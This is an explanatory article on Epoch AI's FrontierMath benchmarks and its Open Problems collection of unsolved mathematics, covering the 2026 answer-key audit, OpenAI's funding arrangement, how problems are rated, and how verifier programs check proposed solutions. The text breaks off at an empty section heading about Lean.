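# FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics, and the first problem AI solved in it

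## From problems with known answers to problems with none

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved problems in research mathematics. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures the progress of artificial intelligence, launched it as a pilot of 14 problems in January 2026 to find out whether AI could solve problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Each problem comes with a computer program that can check a proposed solution, although nobody had a solution when the problem entered the collection. In March 2026, Epoch AI announced in *First AI solution on FrontierMath* that AI had solved one of them, a question about hypergraphs (sets of points, each with a list of subsets of those points) that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had left open in a 2019 paper. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution by prompting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.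 Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem on 31 July 2026, in the same update that enlarged the collection to 50 problems, because it had decided in hindsight that the problem fell short of the minimum bar for notability, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath*, the collection's main page.

An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Open problems are hard to use in a benchmark because marking normally requires an answer key, which Epoch's earlier benchmark had.

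### Tiers 1–4

Epoch published that earlier benchmark, at first called just FrontierMath, on 8 November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented hundreds of original, unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem would typically take a specialist hours or days. Harder questions were needed because leading models already scored above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two standard tests of school and competition mathematics. None of the six models Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the FrontierMath problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems and called them "extremely challenging".

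Every problem's answer is an exact integer or an object such as a matrix or an algebraic expression, which a computer can compare with the answer on file. The problem writers made the answers large or complicated so that a guess would have less than a 1% chance of success. Under the test conditions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason and run short Python programs, using up to one million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It then submits a small program that returns its answer. A match earns one point and anything else earns nothing, regardless of the reasoning. The software that gives a model its tools and budget is called a scaffold.

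The tiers rank problems by difficulty. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), puts Tier 1 near hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 at the level of advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 close to the exploratory research of an early doctorate. Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each spent some weeks on a small research project in their own field, then turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. The best model at the time scored about 5%, and Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

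AI took fourteen months to solve every problem in Tier 4 at least once. On the original problems, the record had already risen from 2% to 24% with OpenAI's o3, and it stood at 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported scores of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model of that name scored 97.6% on Tier 4, against 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Forty right answers out of 41 would give 97.6%, and Epoch keeps 41 of the tier's present problems private. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, as 量子位 reported on 12 September, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate strong models.

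Scores of this kind depend partly on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show an ability it has through better prompts, tools or repeated attempts. When Epoch AI ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten times on Tier 4 and counted a problem as solved if any run solved it, the model scored 38%, the same as the Pro version. Elicitation matters even more for open problems, where a single success is enough. GPT-5.4 Pro solved nothing when Epoch first tried it on the Open Problems collection, but two other people got the hypergraph solution from the same model.

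### The audit of 2026

An answer key can also be wrong, and two estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were far too low. At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues had second reviewers check a random sample of the problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* used 10% as a cautious estimate of the true rate.

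According to 量子位, OpenAI found more mistakes than it expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI then began an independent audit. Epoch AI had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, search the problems for suspicious points and asked mathematicians to review them one by one. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags looked valid. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI had found errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. The benchmark now has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

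The March and September scores on Tier 4 therefore come from different sets of problems, and some of the rise between them may be due to the corrections and removals. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% corresponds to 18 problems out of 48. If it had failed all 12 of the corrected problems and all 7 of the removed ones, and would have solved all 12 once they were corrected, its score would have risen to 30 out of 41, or 73%. That is the most the changes could have added, and GPT-6 Astra's result six months later was a large advance even on that score.

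### OpenAI's part in the first benchmark

OpenAI paid for the first FrontierMath, but most people learned this late. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 still being prepared, for which it would receive only the problem statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

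Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly. It asked before the launch in November 2024 but did not get permission until shortly before the announcement of o3, the model that raised the record to 24%. When Epoch then disclosed the funding, it did not say who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details of the sponsorship. The agreement did not prevent Epoch from telling them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch conceded that it should have communicated with them more systematically and openly.

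The worry was a practical one. A company that holds the solutions could train a model on them, and the model's score would then measure memory. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, calls the o3 result "somewhat controversial" for this reason and reports that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from using the problems for training. Outsiders had no way to check a verbal agreement. They can, however, compare a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the rest, and Epoch AI published that comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

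| Problem set | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% solved | 42% solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% solved | 55% solved |

The gaps point in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. This is decent evidence against wholesale memorisation, but weaker evidence against a small advantage, because the withheld part of Tier 4 had only 20 problems.

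Epoch set up Open Problems on different terms. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported the work with a grant, and Epoch AI describes the collection as independently developed and "owned solely by Epoch". Only OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs so far, but anyone else may buy the same access. There is also much less reason than before to suspect a sponsor of obtaining the solutions in advance, because nobody has them.

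### What a known answer leaves out

Someone already knows the answer to every question in Tiers 1–4. A model that gets them all right has matched what experts can do, but it has added nothing to mathematics. The solver can also be confident that an answer exists and that existing methods reach it, because each problem was written from a known result. With an open problem, the natural approach may fail, and there may be no solution of the desired form.

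Short answers are also a problem because a solver can sometimes reach one without doing the mathematics the author had in mind, and a score alone does not show when this has happened. When Tier 4 appeared, models had solved three of its problems across all test runs, and according to 量子位 those solutions rested on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

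The blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written when OpenAI's o3-mini was a current model, took the objection further. It argued that contests with whole-number answers, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, usually require rather different skills from proof-based contests and from mathematicians' work. This is still a valid point about what the older test can measure, but it is no longer a good reason to expect little from AI in research. By July 2026, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* noted, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own.

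More direct evidence had begun to appear by the time Epoch launched Open Problems. AI systems had solved several of the problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. These were real open problems, so solving one added something to mathematics, but it was hard to judge how much. In the launch post for the new collection, *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI questioned whether the problems were mathematically significant, how hard people had tried to solve them, and whether the solutions revealed anything new about the abilities of AI. Erdős left a very large number of problems, and they vary greatly in importance. Some have resisted serious effort for decades, while others may be open mainly because few people have tried them. On an episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* that January, with the mathematician Daniel Litt as guest, one speaker found it odd that AI had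 not already resolved many mildly interesting conjectures, and thought that such results were arguably just starting to come in.

A company or an enthusiast who announces that a model has solved an open problem also need not disclose how many others it attempted, what the attempts cost, or how much of the thinking a person did. Adamczewski and Bloom judged in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study. In their benchmark, a later companion to Open Problems, every model works alone on the same fixed list of Erdős problems with the same budget. Epoch AI speaks of giving AI's contributions a "denominator", a stable list of worthwhile problems against which to count the successes. For Open Problems, it asked mathematicians to rate each problem's importance before anyone had solved it, so that an impressive solution could not inflate the rating.

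The answers still had to be checked. Mathematicians usually settle an open problem with a proof, published as a paper in ordinary prose. Checking such a paper is slow, experts make mistakes at it, and Epoch AI did not think that AI could yet do it reliably for advanced material. Some problems, though, can be answered with a construction, which is an explicit object, or a recipe for producing objects, that shows something of the kind exists. For example, proving Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, requires an argument that covers infinitely many numbers, but one counterexample would refute it. A computer could confirm the counterexample by arithmetic as long as the number was not astronomically large. Epoch limited its collection to problems where a program can check the submitted answer. For the hypergraph problem, the solver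 had to submit a recipe for building hypergraphs larger, by a constant factor, than the best known bound guaranteed.

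## How problems are proposed, rated and admitted

Most of the problems come from working mathematicians, whom Epoch AI pays to prepare them. In a call for contributors on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics video channel, Epoch AI set five conditions for a problem. The problem must be unsolved, and at least two professional mathematicians must have tried to solve it. A solution must be worth publishing in at least a standard specialty journal, and it must be at least somewhat likely to lead to further new mathematics. A typical laptop must be able to check a proposed solution with high confidence in under an hour. It must also be likely that a solution checkable in this way exists.

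None of these conditions is about how hard a problem is for AI. Epoch AI explained in the launch post that it wanted problems that mathematicians knew from their own research and would like to see solved, whether or not they were hard for AI.

### From proposal to contract

After a mathematician proposes a problem, they discuss the details with Epoch AI, which then typically offers a paid contract. The mathematician writes an account of the problem's history and significance, the exact prompt for AI systems, and a verifier, which is a program that accepts or rejects proposed solutions. The verifier must come with documentation and test cases. The mathematician also fills in a short survey about the problem. Epoch bases the pay on the amount of work, which depends mostly on how complicated the verifier is.

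Epoch AI says these payments are the main cost of the collection. The Schmidt Sciences grant supported the pilot, and sales of access to the verifiers help pay for new problems. Epoch needs a steady supply of them because each solution leaves one fewer unsolved problem in the collection. Contributors remain free to work on their own problems. Under the terms Epoch set at launch, if a verifier accepts a buyer's solution, the buyer must report it to Epoch and the contributor, and all three share the right to publish it.

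Will Brian, one of the two mathematicians who had left the hypergraph question open, contributed it to the collection. Epoch's staff supplied at least one of the pilot's 14 problems, a well-known question about the symmetries of polynomials. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* includes their survey answers, which are a good example of how the pilot's ratings worked.

### The questionnaire

A symmetry of a polynomial's roots is a way of rearranging them that keeps every algebraic relation between them true. For x² − 2, swapping the roots √2 and −√2 is a symmetry. The symmetries of a polynomial's roots form its Galois group. The inverse Galois problem is to determine whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients.

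Mathematicians have paid special attention to the 26 sporadic groups, which are the finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of all finite groups) that belong to no infinite family. Between 1984 and 1989, they showed that 25 of the 26 are Galois groups in this sense. The exception was the Mathieu group M23. The pilot problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M23 and whose coefficients are integers of fewer than 100 digits. Epoch's staff rated it as follows:

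| Survey item | Answer for the M23 problem |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians highly familiar with the problem | Most of those in a subfield, about 100 |
| Mathematicians who have made a serious attempt | 5–10 |
| Time an expert would need to solve it | 3–12 months |
| Notability of a solution | A major advance in a subfield |
| Likely place of publication | A strong specialty journal |
| Chance that a solution leads to more interesting mathematics | Fairly likely |
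| Probability that the problem is solvable as stated | 95–99% |

In the pilot, the estimated number of mathematicians who had seriously attempted a problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Contributors also estimated how long the mathematician most capable of solving the problem would need, working on it full time, to have a 50% chance of success. These estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Most contributors stressed that their guesses might be no better than noise, but Epoch AI published them because it thought that such a wide range carried at least a little information.

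The M23 estimate shows why these figures are hard to interpret. The problem was rated at 3–12 months, although it had been the last unsolved case of its kind for more than 35 years. These are compatible because few mathematicians had seriously tried it, and the survey imagines an ideal solver who works on nothing else. That assumption also means that an actual solution can hardly confirm or refute the estimate. Huang, Jackson and colleagues have since produced a polynomial of the desired kind in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, but they were a team of six and worked with AI.

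The number of attempts is more reliable, since specialists usually know who has worked on what, but it doesn't measure importance. According to an earlier version of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian also answered 5–10 for his problem, which he placed two levels of notability below M23.

### Book graphs and knots

The pilot used four tiers of notability, from lowest to highest: Moderately Interesting, Solid Result, Major Advance and Breakthrough. Epoch aimed to spread the problems evenly across them.

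The Moderately Interesting problem concerns book graphs. The book graph Bₙ consists of n triangles that share one edge, like pages attached to a spine. If every pair of points in a large enough set is joined by a red or blue line, the lines must contain a red Bₙ₋₁ or a blue Bₙ, however they are coloured. The Ramsey number R(Bₙ₋₁, Bₙ) is the smallest number of points that guarantees this.

For n = 2, the colouring must contain neither a red triangle nor two blue triangles that share an edge. Six points can be coloured this way by splitting them into two groups of three, with red lines between the groups and blue lines inside each group. Any three points include two from the same group, so there is no red triangle. The blue lines form two triangles, which share no edge. The Ramsey number is therefore at least 7.

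In 1978, Cecil Rousseau and James Sheehan proved that 4n − 1 points are always enough, which gives 7 for n = 2. The open question is whether 4n − 2 points are too few for every n. According to the pilot's write-up, Epoch AI's *Ramsey numbers for book graphs*, recent work has settled this for every n up to 21, and whenever 2n − 1 is a prime or a power of a prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. To solve the problem, an AI system has to write a program that takes n and returns a suitable colouring of the lines between 4n − 2 points.

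The write-up makes modest claims about the problem's difficulty and importance. A specialist could probably extend the known cases to about n = 30 with days or weeks of computing, but several researchers had tried and failed to find a construction for all n. Finding one would interest computational graph theorists and would probably help with other Ramsey numbers. This assessment looks fair so far. Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* reports that David Turturean, using a system built on GPT-5.2 Pro and later GPT-5.4 Pro, found two more infinite families of cases and filled in all the remaining ones up to n = 56. Others have added further cases, but Epoch still lists the general problem as unsolved.

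The Breakthrough problem concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops. A knot diagram is a flat drawing of the loop that shows which strand passes over the other at each crossing. Swapping the strands at one crossing is a crossing change, and the unknotting number is the smallest number of crossing changes needed to turn the knot into an unknotted loop. The problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot's unknotting number is exactly one.

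In 1961, Wolfgang Haken published an algorithm that determines whether a diagram shows the plain loop. One could therefore go through a knot's diagrams, try each crossing change, and test the result. But every knot has infinitely many diagrams, and the right crossing change sometimes appears only in a diagram more complicated than the simplest one. If the unknotting number is one, the search will eventually succeed. Otherwise it will run forever, because nobody knows how many diagrams it must check before it can safely stop.

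Epoch AI's *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one* describes its problem as the simplest open case of one of the basic unsolved problems in knot theory, and says a solution would be a major result whether or not such an algorithm exists. In 1958, Andrey Markov proved that no algorithm can decide whether two smooth four-dimensional spaces are equivalent, and the write-up considers a similar negative answer plausible here, though the contributor was optimistic that an algorithm exists. Epoch removed the problem from the collection in July 2026 because the verifier could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough, according to Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One*. Epoch also removed one of the pilot's Solid Result problems that day for the same reason, according to Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities*. That problem asked for a surface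 with unusually many singular points (roughly, points where a surface is not smooth).

### The expansion and the editorial board

The collection changed little in its first six months. On 24 February, Epoch added two problems, one about a type of matrix and one about equations in whole numbers. On 5 March, it removed a problem after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. Then, on 31 July, Epoch expanded the collection to 50 problems and removed three older ones, including the hypergraph problem. Judging by Epoch's changelog, about three-quarters of the enlarged collection was new.

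Epoch had by then recruited an editorial board of three mathematicians: Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. Mathematicians still proposed the problems, but the board reviewed the submissions for notability. Epoch AI also published a definition of each tier:

| Tier | Definition | Example from the pilot |
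|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | Someone posed the problem at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has links to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme. | Book graphs |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their median output dealt with problems of this calibre. The problem would probably attract little attention outside its subfield. | Surfaces with many singular points |
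| Major Advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory or graph theory, would take note and would probably find time to understand at least the outline of the solution. | M23 |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician would want to know about the result even if it lay outside their area. It would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. | Unknotting number one |

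When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch chose the lower one. It reasoned that downgrading a problem after someone had solved it would be disappointing, whereas it could always point out that a solution was more interesting than expected. This policy makes a success in one of the upper tiers more convincing. It helps less with problems that may not merit even the lowest tier, which Epoch can only admit or leave out.

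The new definitions are also easiest to compare with the pilot's standards in the bottom tier. Under the pilot's call for contributors, failed attempts by two mathematicians were enough. A Moderately Interesting problem now needs attempts by two independent teams and must have been open for ten years, so the hypergraph problem, from a 2019 paper, would have been too recent. The standard for a Major Advance seems to have risen as well. The pilot questionnaire defined it as a major advance "in a subfield", while the later definition refers to the typical person in an area as broad as number theory.

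A contributor knows the problem and its literature better than almost anyone, but may overrate a question from their own research. Pay is less likely to bias contributors, since Epoch tied it to the work and not to the rating. The pilot's record suggests that some ratings were inflated. Of the sixteen problems admitted by the end of February, Epoch had removed four by the end of July, two of them because it judged that they did not matter enough.

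The three board members can compare problems from different fields, but they cannot be specialists in all of them. In the board's commentary, published by Epoch AI, Litt wrote that he does "not care for" some of the problems, though he was willing to defer to specialists. Bloom said that tastes differ widely among mathematicians, including on the board, and he expected every mathematician to wonder why some problems were included. He thought one could realistically hope only that each problem is reasonably difficult and interests at least some mathematicians. The tiers are best read as the considered opinion of a few informed people, and are more useful for distinguishing a Breakthrough from a Moderately Interesting problem than for separating neighbouring tiers.

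The board members also differ somewhat on difficulty, which the tiers do not measure. Romik considers a problem's being open a strong and honest signal that it is hard. Bloom, who is more cautious, wrote that the problems have all received serious study and there is a reasonable chance that they lie beyond current techniques, but that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem until somebody found a short and elegant proof. Litt thinks that some solutions may already be implicit in the existing literature. Being open is a fairly strong signal of difficulty when 50 mathematicians have attempted a problem but a weak one when only two or three have, and the pilot contained both kinds of problem.

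Visitors to the website can sort the enlarged collection by notability, problem type and field (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Combinatorics and number theory are overrepresented, as they were in the pilot, because they have the most problems that a program can check. Epoch AI has also included some of the more discrete topics from other areas, such as knot theory. One current problem, from voting theory, concerns the election of committees.

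### Problems that may have no solution

Epoch rejects problems whose solutions a program cannot check. It also rejects problems that ask for something most mathematicians believe does not exist, such as a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If they are right, an AI system's failure to find one does not measure its abilities. Epoch also drops a problem if people solve it first, which happened to one accepted problem while the collection was in preparation.

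Some of the remaining problems are probably impossible. The desired object may not exist, or it may be too large for the verifier to handle. For the pilot, Epoch AI wanted problems that their contributors considered at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, taking into account any limit on the size of the solution. Contributors who gave a figure between 50% and 80% were often very unsure of it.

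For the enlarged collection, Epoch AI combined very rough guesses about each problem and concluded that at least 10% were very likely unsolvable, and that the share was "probably (hopefully) less than 40%". In a collection of 50, that would be between 5 and 20 problems. If every problem had exactly an 80% chance of being solvable, the pilot's target, one would expect 10 of the 50 to be unsolvable, which is within that range. A 40% share would correspond to an average chance of only 60%, well below the target.

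The range is wider partly because Epoch relaxed its policy. In the pilot, it tried to include only problems that were at least likely to have a solution. It later accepted problems, especially important ones, for which mathematicians have no clear opinion on whether a solution exists. One problem in the enlarged collection amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture says that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be matched continuously with the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched smoothly with it. A counterexample would be a remarkable discovery, but if the conjecture is true, the problem has no solution.

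This seems a reasonable trade-off. A collection limited to problems that are very likely solvable would leave out some of the questions mathematicians most want answered, and solving one problem means just as much if others are impossible. Failures are harder to interpret, because a problem that AI has not solved may have no solution. Epoch considers failure on every problem in a tier more informative, and increasingly so as the collection grows. Litt pointed out that nobody will ever know when AI has solved every solvable problem in the collection.

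Epoch AI also keeps revising its guesses about the problems. On 16 September 2026, it removed a Solid Result problem that asked for a counterexample to a conjecture in algebraic combinatorics. It was no longer confident enough that a counterexample small enough for the verifier existed, according to its *A Negative Coefficient in a Stretched Littlewood–Richardson Polynomial*. The verifier cannot confirm a proof that a problem has no solution, so Epoch AI leaves that judgement to the mathematical community. Once mathematicians accept such a proof, Epoch AI will mark the problem as solved by AI if AI did most of the work, and will remove the problem if people did.

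## How a program checks an answer nobody knows

A verifier can work without an answer key because some mathematical objects are much easier to recognise than to find. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a generator–verifier gap. The contributor must state exactly which properties the object should have, but does not have to know what it looks like. Some of Epoch's verifiers check a single object, some run an algorithm that the solver submits, and some accept numerical evidence that falls short of proof.

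### Checking a single object

The matrix problem that Epoch added in February 2026 asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix of order n is a square grid with n rows and n columns, filled with the numbers +1 and −1, in which every two rows are orthogonal. Two rows are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. Here is one of order 4:

```
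Row 1:   +1  +1  +1  +1
Row 2:   +1  −1  +1  −1
Row 3:   +1  +1  −1  −1
Row 4:   +1  −1  −1  +1
```

It has six pairs of rows to check:

| Rows | Products of the entries | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 |

Any row multiplied by itself gives 4, because each of the four products is +1. Mathematicians write all of this as HHᵀ = 4I, where H is the matrix, Hᵀ is H with its rows turned into columns, and I is the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For order n, the condition is HHᵀ = nI.

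The check at order 668 is the same. There are 222,778 pairs of rows with 668 products each, or about 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can handle easily. After three people and Anthropic's Claude produced a Hadamard matrix of that order in August 2026, the mathematician Ion Nechita checked it on a phone, using about 20 lines of Python written by an AI tool (Nechita 2026, *New Hadamard matrices*).

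Finding the matrix was much harder. A grid of this size has 446,224 entries, so the number of ways to fill it has more than 134,000 digits. Mathematicians narrow the search by building the matrix from four circulant blocks. Each row of a circulant block is the row above it shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole block. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) describes the new matrix as four blocks of order 166 inside a border four entries wide. That leaves 664 signs to choose for the blocks, but the number of possible choices still has 200 digits.

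Order 668 had been the smallest unsolved case for about twenty years. In the spring of 2026, Williamson, Yacobi and Zinn-Justin used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to guide a search for Hadamard matrices (*Generating Hadamard matrices with transformers*). The largest they found had order 252.

Checking the matrix does not show how the team found it. The August announcement gave matrices for 668 and eleven larger orders but no method, so Egan and colleagues looked for clues in the matrices. At some of the larger orders, they found signs of how the team had narrowed its search, but none at 668.

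Some objects take much more work to check. A solution to Epoch AI's *The Jones Unknot Conjecture* is a knot that cannot be untangled into a plain loop but has the same Jones polynomial as one. The Jones polynomial is an algebraic expression computed from a drawing of a knot, and for a plain loop it equals 1. The verifier computes this polynomial and then knot Floer homology, which is harder to compute, to confirm that the knot is not just a tangled plain loop. The drawing may have at most 100 crossings, and the computations may take up to 15 minutes each and 30 minutes in total.

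The time depends on how the solver draws the knot. When Epoch AI tried drawings with 55 to 80 crossings, the second computation took from under a second to several minutes, and drawings with more crossings often took less time. The prompt therefore advises solvers to submit a narrow drawing. Even so, if a knot of the desired kind exists, the smallest one may be too large for the verifier.

### Running a submitted algorithm

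Other problems require a construction for every whole number n, and no program can check infinitely many objects. The solver instead submits an algorithm that takes n and returns the object for that n. The verifier runs the algorithm on a challenge set of values that have no known construction and are large enough to make a search hopeless. Epoch AI regards success on all of them as strong evidence that the algorithm works in general.

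In the book graph problem, for example, the submitted program must produce a colouring with neither a red book of n − 1 triangles nor a blue book of n triangles. According to Epoch AI, each call may take up to one minute for n up to 100.

A program can check a colouring by counting triangles. Each triangle in a red book consists of the shared red line and one other point, joined in red to both ends of that line. So for each red line, the program counts the points joined to both ends in red, and rejects the colouring if there are more than n − 2. It does the same for blue lines, with a limit of n − 1. At n = 100 there are 398 points and 79,003 lines, so the program has to check about 31 million combinations of a line and a point, which is again easy for a laptop.

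The time limit is meant to stop a program from searching afresh for each n. But a program could instead store a good colouring for every value in the challenge set, and it would pass a finite test just as a general rule would. The test is therefore convincing only as long as nobody can find those colourings one by one. That condition becomes less certain as AI systems solve individual cases, which by August 2026 included n = 70, 86, 127 and 233.

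The surface problem was one of two that Epoch withdrew in July because of their verifiers. To guard against isolated successes, Epoch had planned to ask for a surface with more singular points each time an AI system found one. The first target was at least 8 singular points, one more than the record. Epoch expected that a system able to meet the rising target ten times would have found a general method.

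### Accepting evidence short of proof

Epoch AI also allows verifiers that look for strong numerical evidence, because this greatly widens the choice of problems. For example, *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* asks for a faster way to split a number into its two prime factors. Anyone can check the factors of one number by multiplying them, but no amount of successfully factored numbers proves that a method is faster in general.

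The verifier generates numbers of a size the solver may choose, then runs the submitted program on up to 20 of them within a total of 30 minutes. For each correct answer, it estimates how long the best existing method would have taken. The program passes if it was more than about 160,000 times as fast as that estimate on at least one number.

Epoch set the cutoff by multiplying three factors: 16 for the processor cores the program might use at once, 10 for errors in the estimate, and 1,000 for the improvement Epoch wants to see. If the program spends all 30 minutes on one number, the best existing method must need about nine years for it on a single core. A fast computer or careful programming could hardly account for such a gap.

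The verifier can miss real discoveries. A method 100 times faster than today's at every size would be remarkable, but it would score zero. Epoch AI acknowledges that notable improvements may fail the test. Such a strict test is sensible for a problem in the Breakthrough tier, where a false success would be more embarrassing than a missed advance.

An answer that passes a test of this kind still needs a proof. In one later case, which involved Galois groups and the 2-adic numbers (a number system based on divisibility by 2), the verifier accepted an answer before anyone had proved it correct. HorizonMath, another benchmark of open problems, has the same limitation. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, it accepts some formulas because they match a known numerical value to many digits, and a language model has to screen out answers that merely copy the digits.

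### Testing the verifiers

A verifier program may contain mistakes, and nobody can test it on a correct answer to the open problem. Epoch therefore uses warm-ups, variants of the problem that mathematicians have already solved. For the hypergraph problem, both the warm-up and a harder version called the single challenge asked for a hypergraph with at most 20 edges and no partition larger than 20. A partition here is a set of vertices that each lie in exactly one edge of some chosen group of edges. Epoch's warm-up required 64 vertices, which people already knew how to do, and the single challenge required 66, which nobody had managed. The full problem asked for an algorithm for all n.

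If the verifier rejects a known solution to the warm-up, the verifier has a fault. Warm-ups also help interpret an AI system's failures. Before launch, Epoch AI gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which generally solved the warm-ups but made little progress on the open problems. The models evidently understood the instructions and knew the subject, so a confusing prompt probably didn't cause their failures on the open problems.

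Epoch also reviews the verifiers' code, partly using AI models. Neither method can rule out every fault. Known solutions mostly show whether a verifier accepts the kinds of answer mathematicians already have in mind, but a new solution may take a form nobody expected. The verifier's author may also have misjudged which tests would identify a real solution. At launch, Epoch warned of "verifier misspecification", meaning that a verifier might accept an answer that lacks the mathematical advance the contributor hoped for.

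### Withdrawals

The three problems Epoch has withdrawn over their verifiers had a different fault. In each case, the verifier might have rejected a correct solution, or there might have been no solution small enough for it to handle. Such faults are harder to notice because a mathematician will look at a wrong answer that the verifier accepts and may find the error, but a wrongly rejected solution looks like any other failed attempt.

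The prompt for the surface problem let solvers describe their surface by one of three methods, labelled A, B and C. On 27 June 2026, Epoch AI changed the prompt and reported that the verifier could not handle Method C without modification. This gap was serious because, according to the contributor's account in Epoch AI's *KLT del Pezzo Surface in Characteristic 3*, mathematicians had used Method C to build the record surface with 7 singular points, so it was a natural way to look for one with 8. Epoch withdrew the problem about a month later.

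The verifier for the unknotting problem, which Epoch AI withdrew on the same day, gave the submitted algorithm 300 hidden knot diagrams with up to 100 crossings each. The algorithm had one hour to determine correctly, for all 300, whether the knot's unknotting number was one. Epoch AI had warned that a collection of ad hoc tricks might pass, because the contributor had to know the unknotting number of each test knot in advance.

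The verifier was at least as likely to make the opposite mistake and reject a correct algorithm. Even an extremely slow algorithm would be a breakthrough, but the verifier allowed an average of 12 seconds per diagram, so a correct algorithm that needed a year would have failed. Epoch did not say in its notice which fault it meant, but the time limit alone would justify the withdrawal.

The Littlewood–Richardson problem, withdrawn on 16 September, had a limit on size. It concerns partitions, which here are lists of whole numbers in descending order, such as (3, 2, 2). A Littlewood–Richardson coefficient is a whole number computed from three such lists. Multiplying every entry in the lists by t turns the coefficient into a polynomial in t. For example, a coefficient of 2 always becomes t + 1. Mathematicians have conjectured that these polynomials never contain a negative coefficient, and the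 problem asked for three lists whose polynomial does.

Checking a proposed counterexample means computing its polynomial and looking for a minus sign, but the amount of computation rises quickly as the lists grow. Epoch AI therefore limited each list to 7 entries with a sum of at most 30. The contributor's account, *Stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients*, says that computing becomes hard at about 6 entries and gives this as one of the main reasons nobody has found a counterexample, but it suggests searching lists of up to 20. The verifier covered only a small part of the range the contributor thought worth searching, and Epoch eventually lost confidence that this part contained a counterexample.

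Three withdrawals are a lot for a collection of this size, and Adamczewski and Bloom call Epoch's custom verifiers error-prone. The faults cast more doubt on AI systems' failures than on their successes. A system that failed on one of these problems might have had a good answer, or might have been looking for something the verifier could never accept.

### Why Epoch did not require Lean

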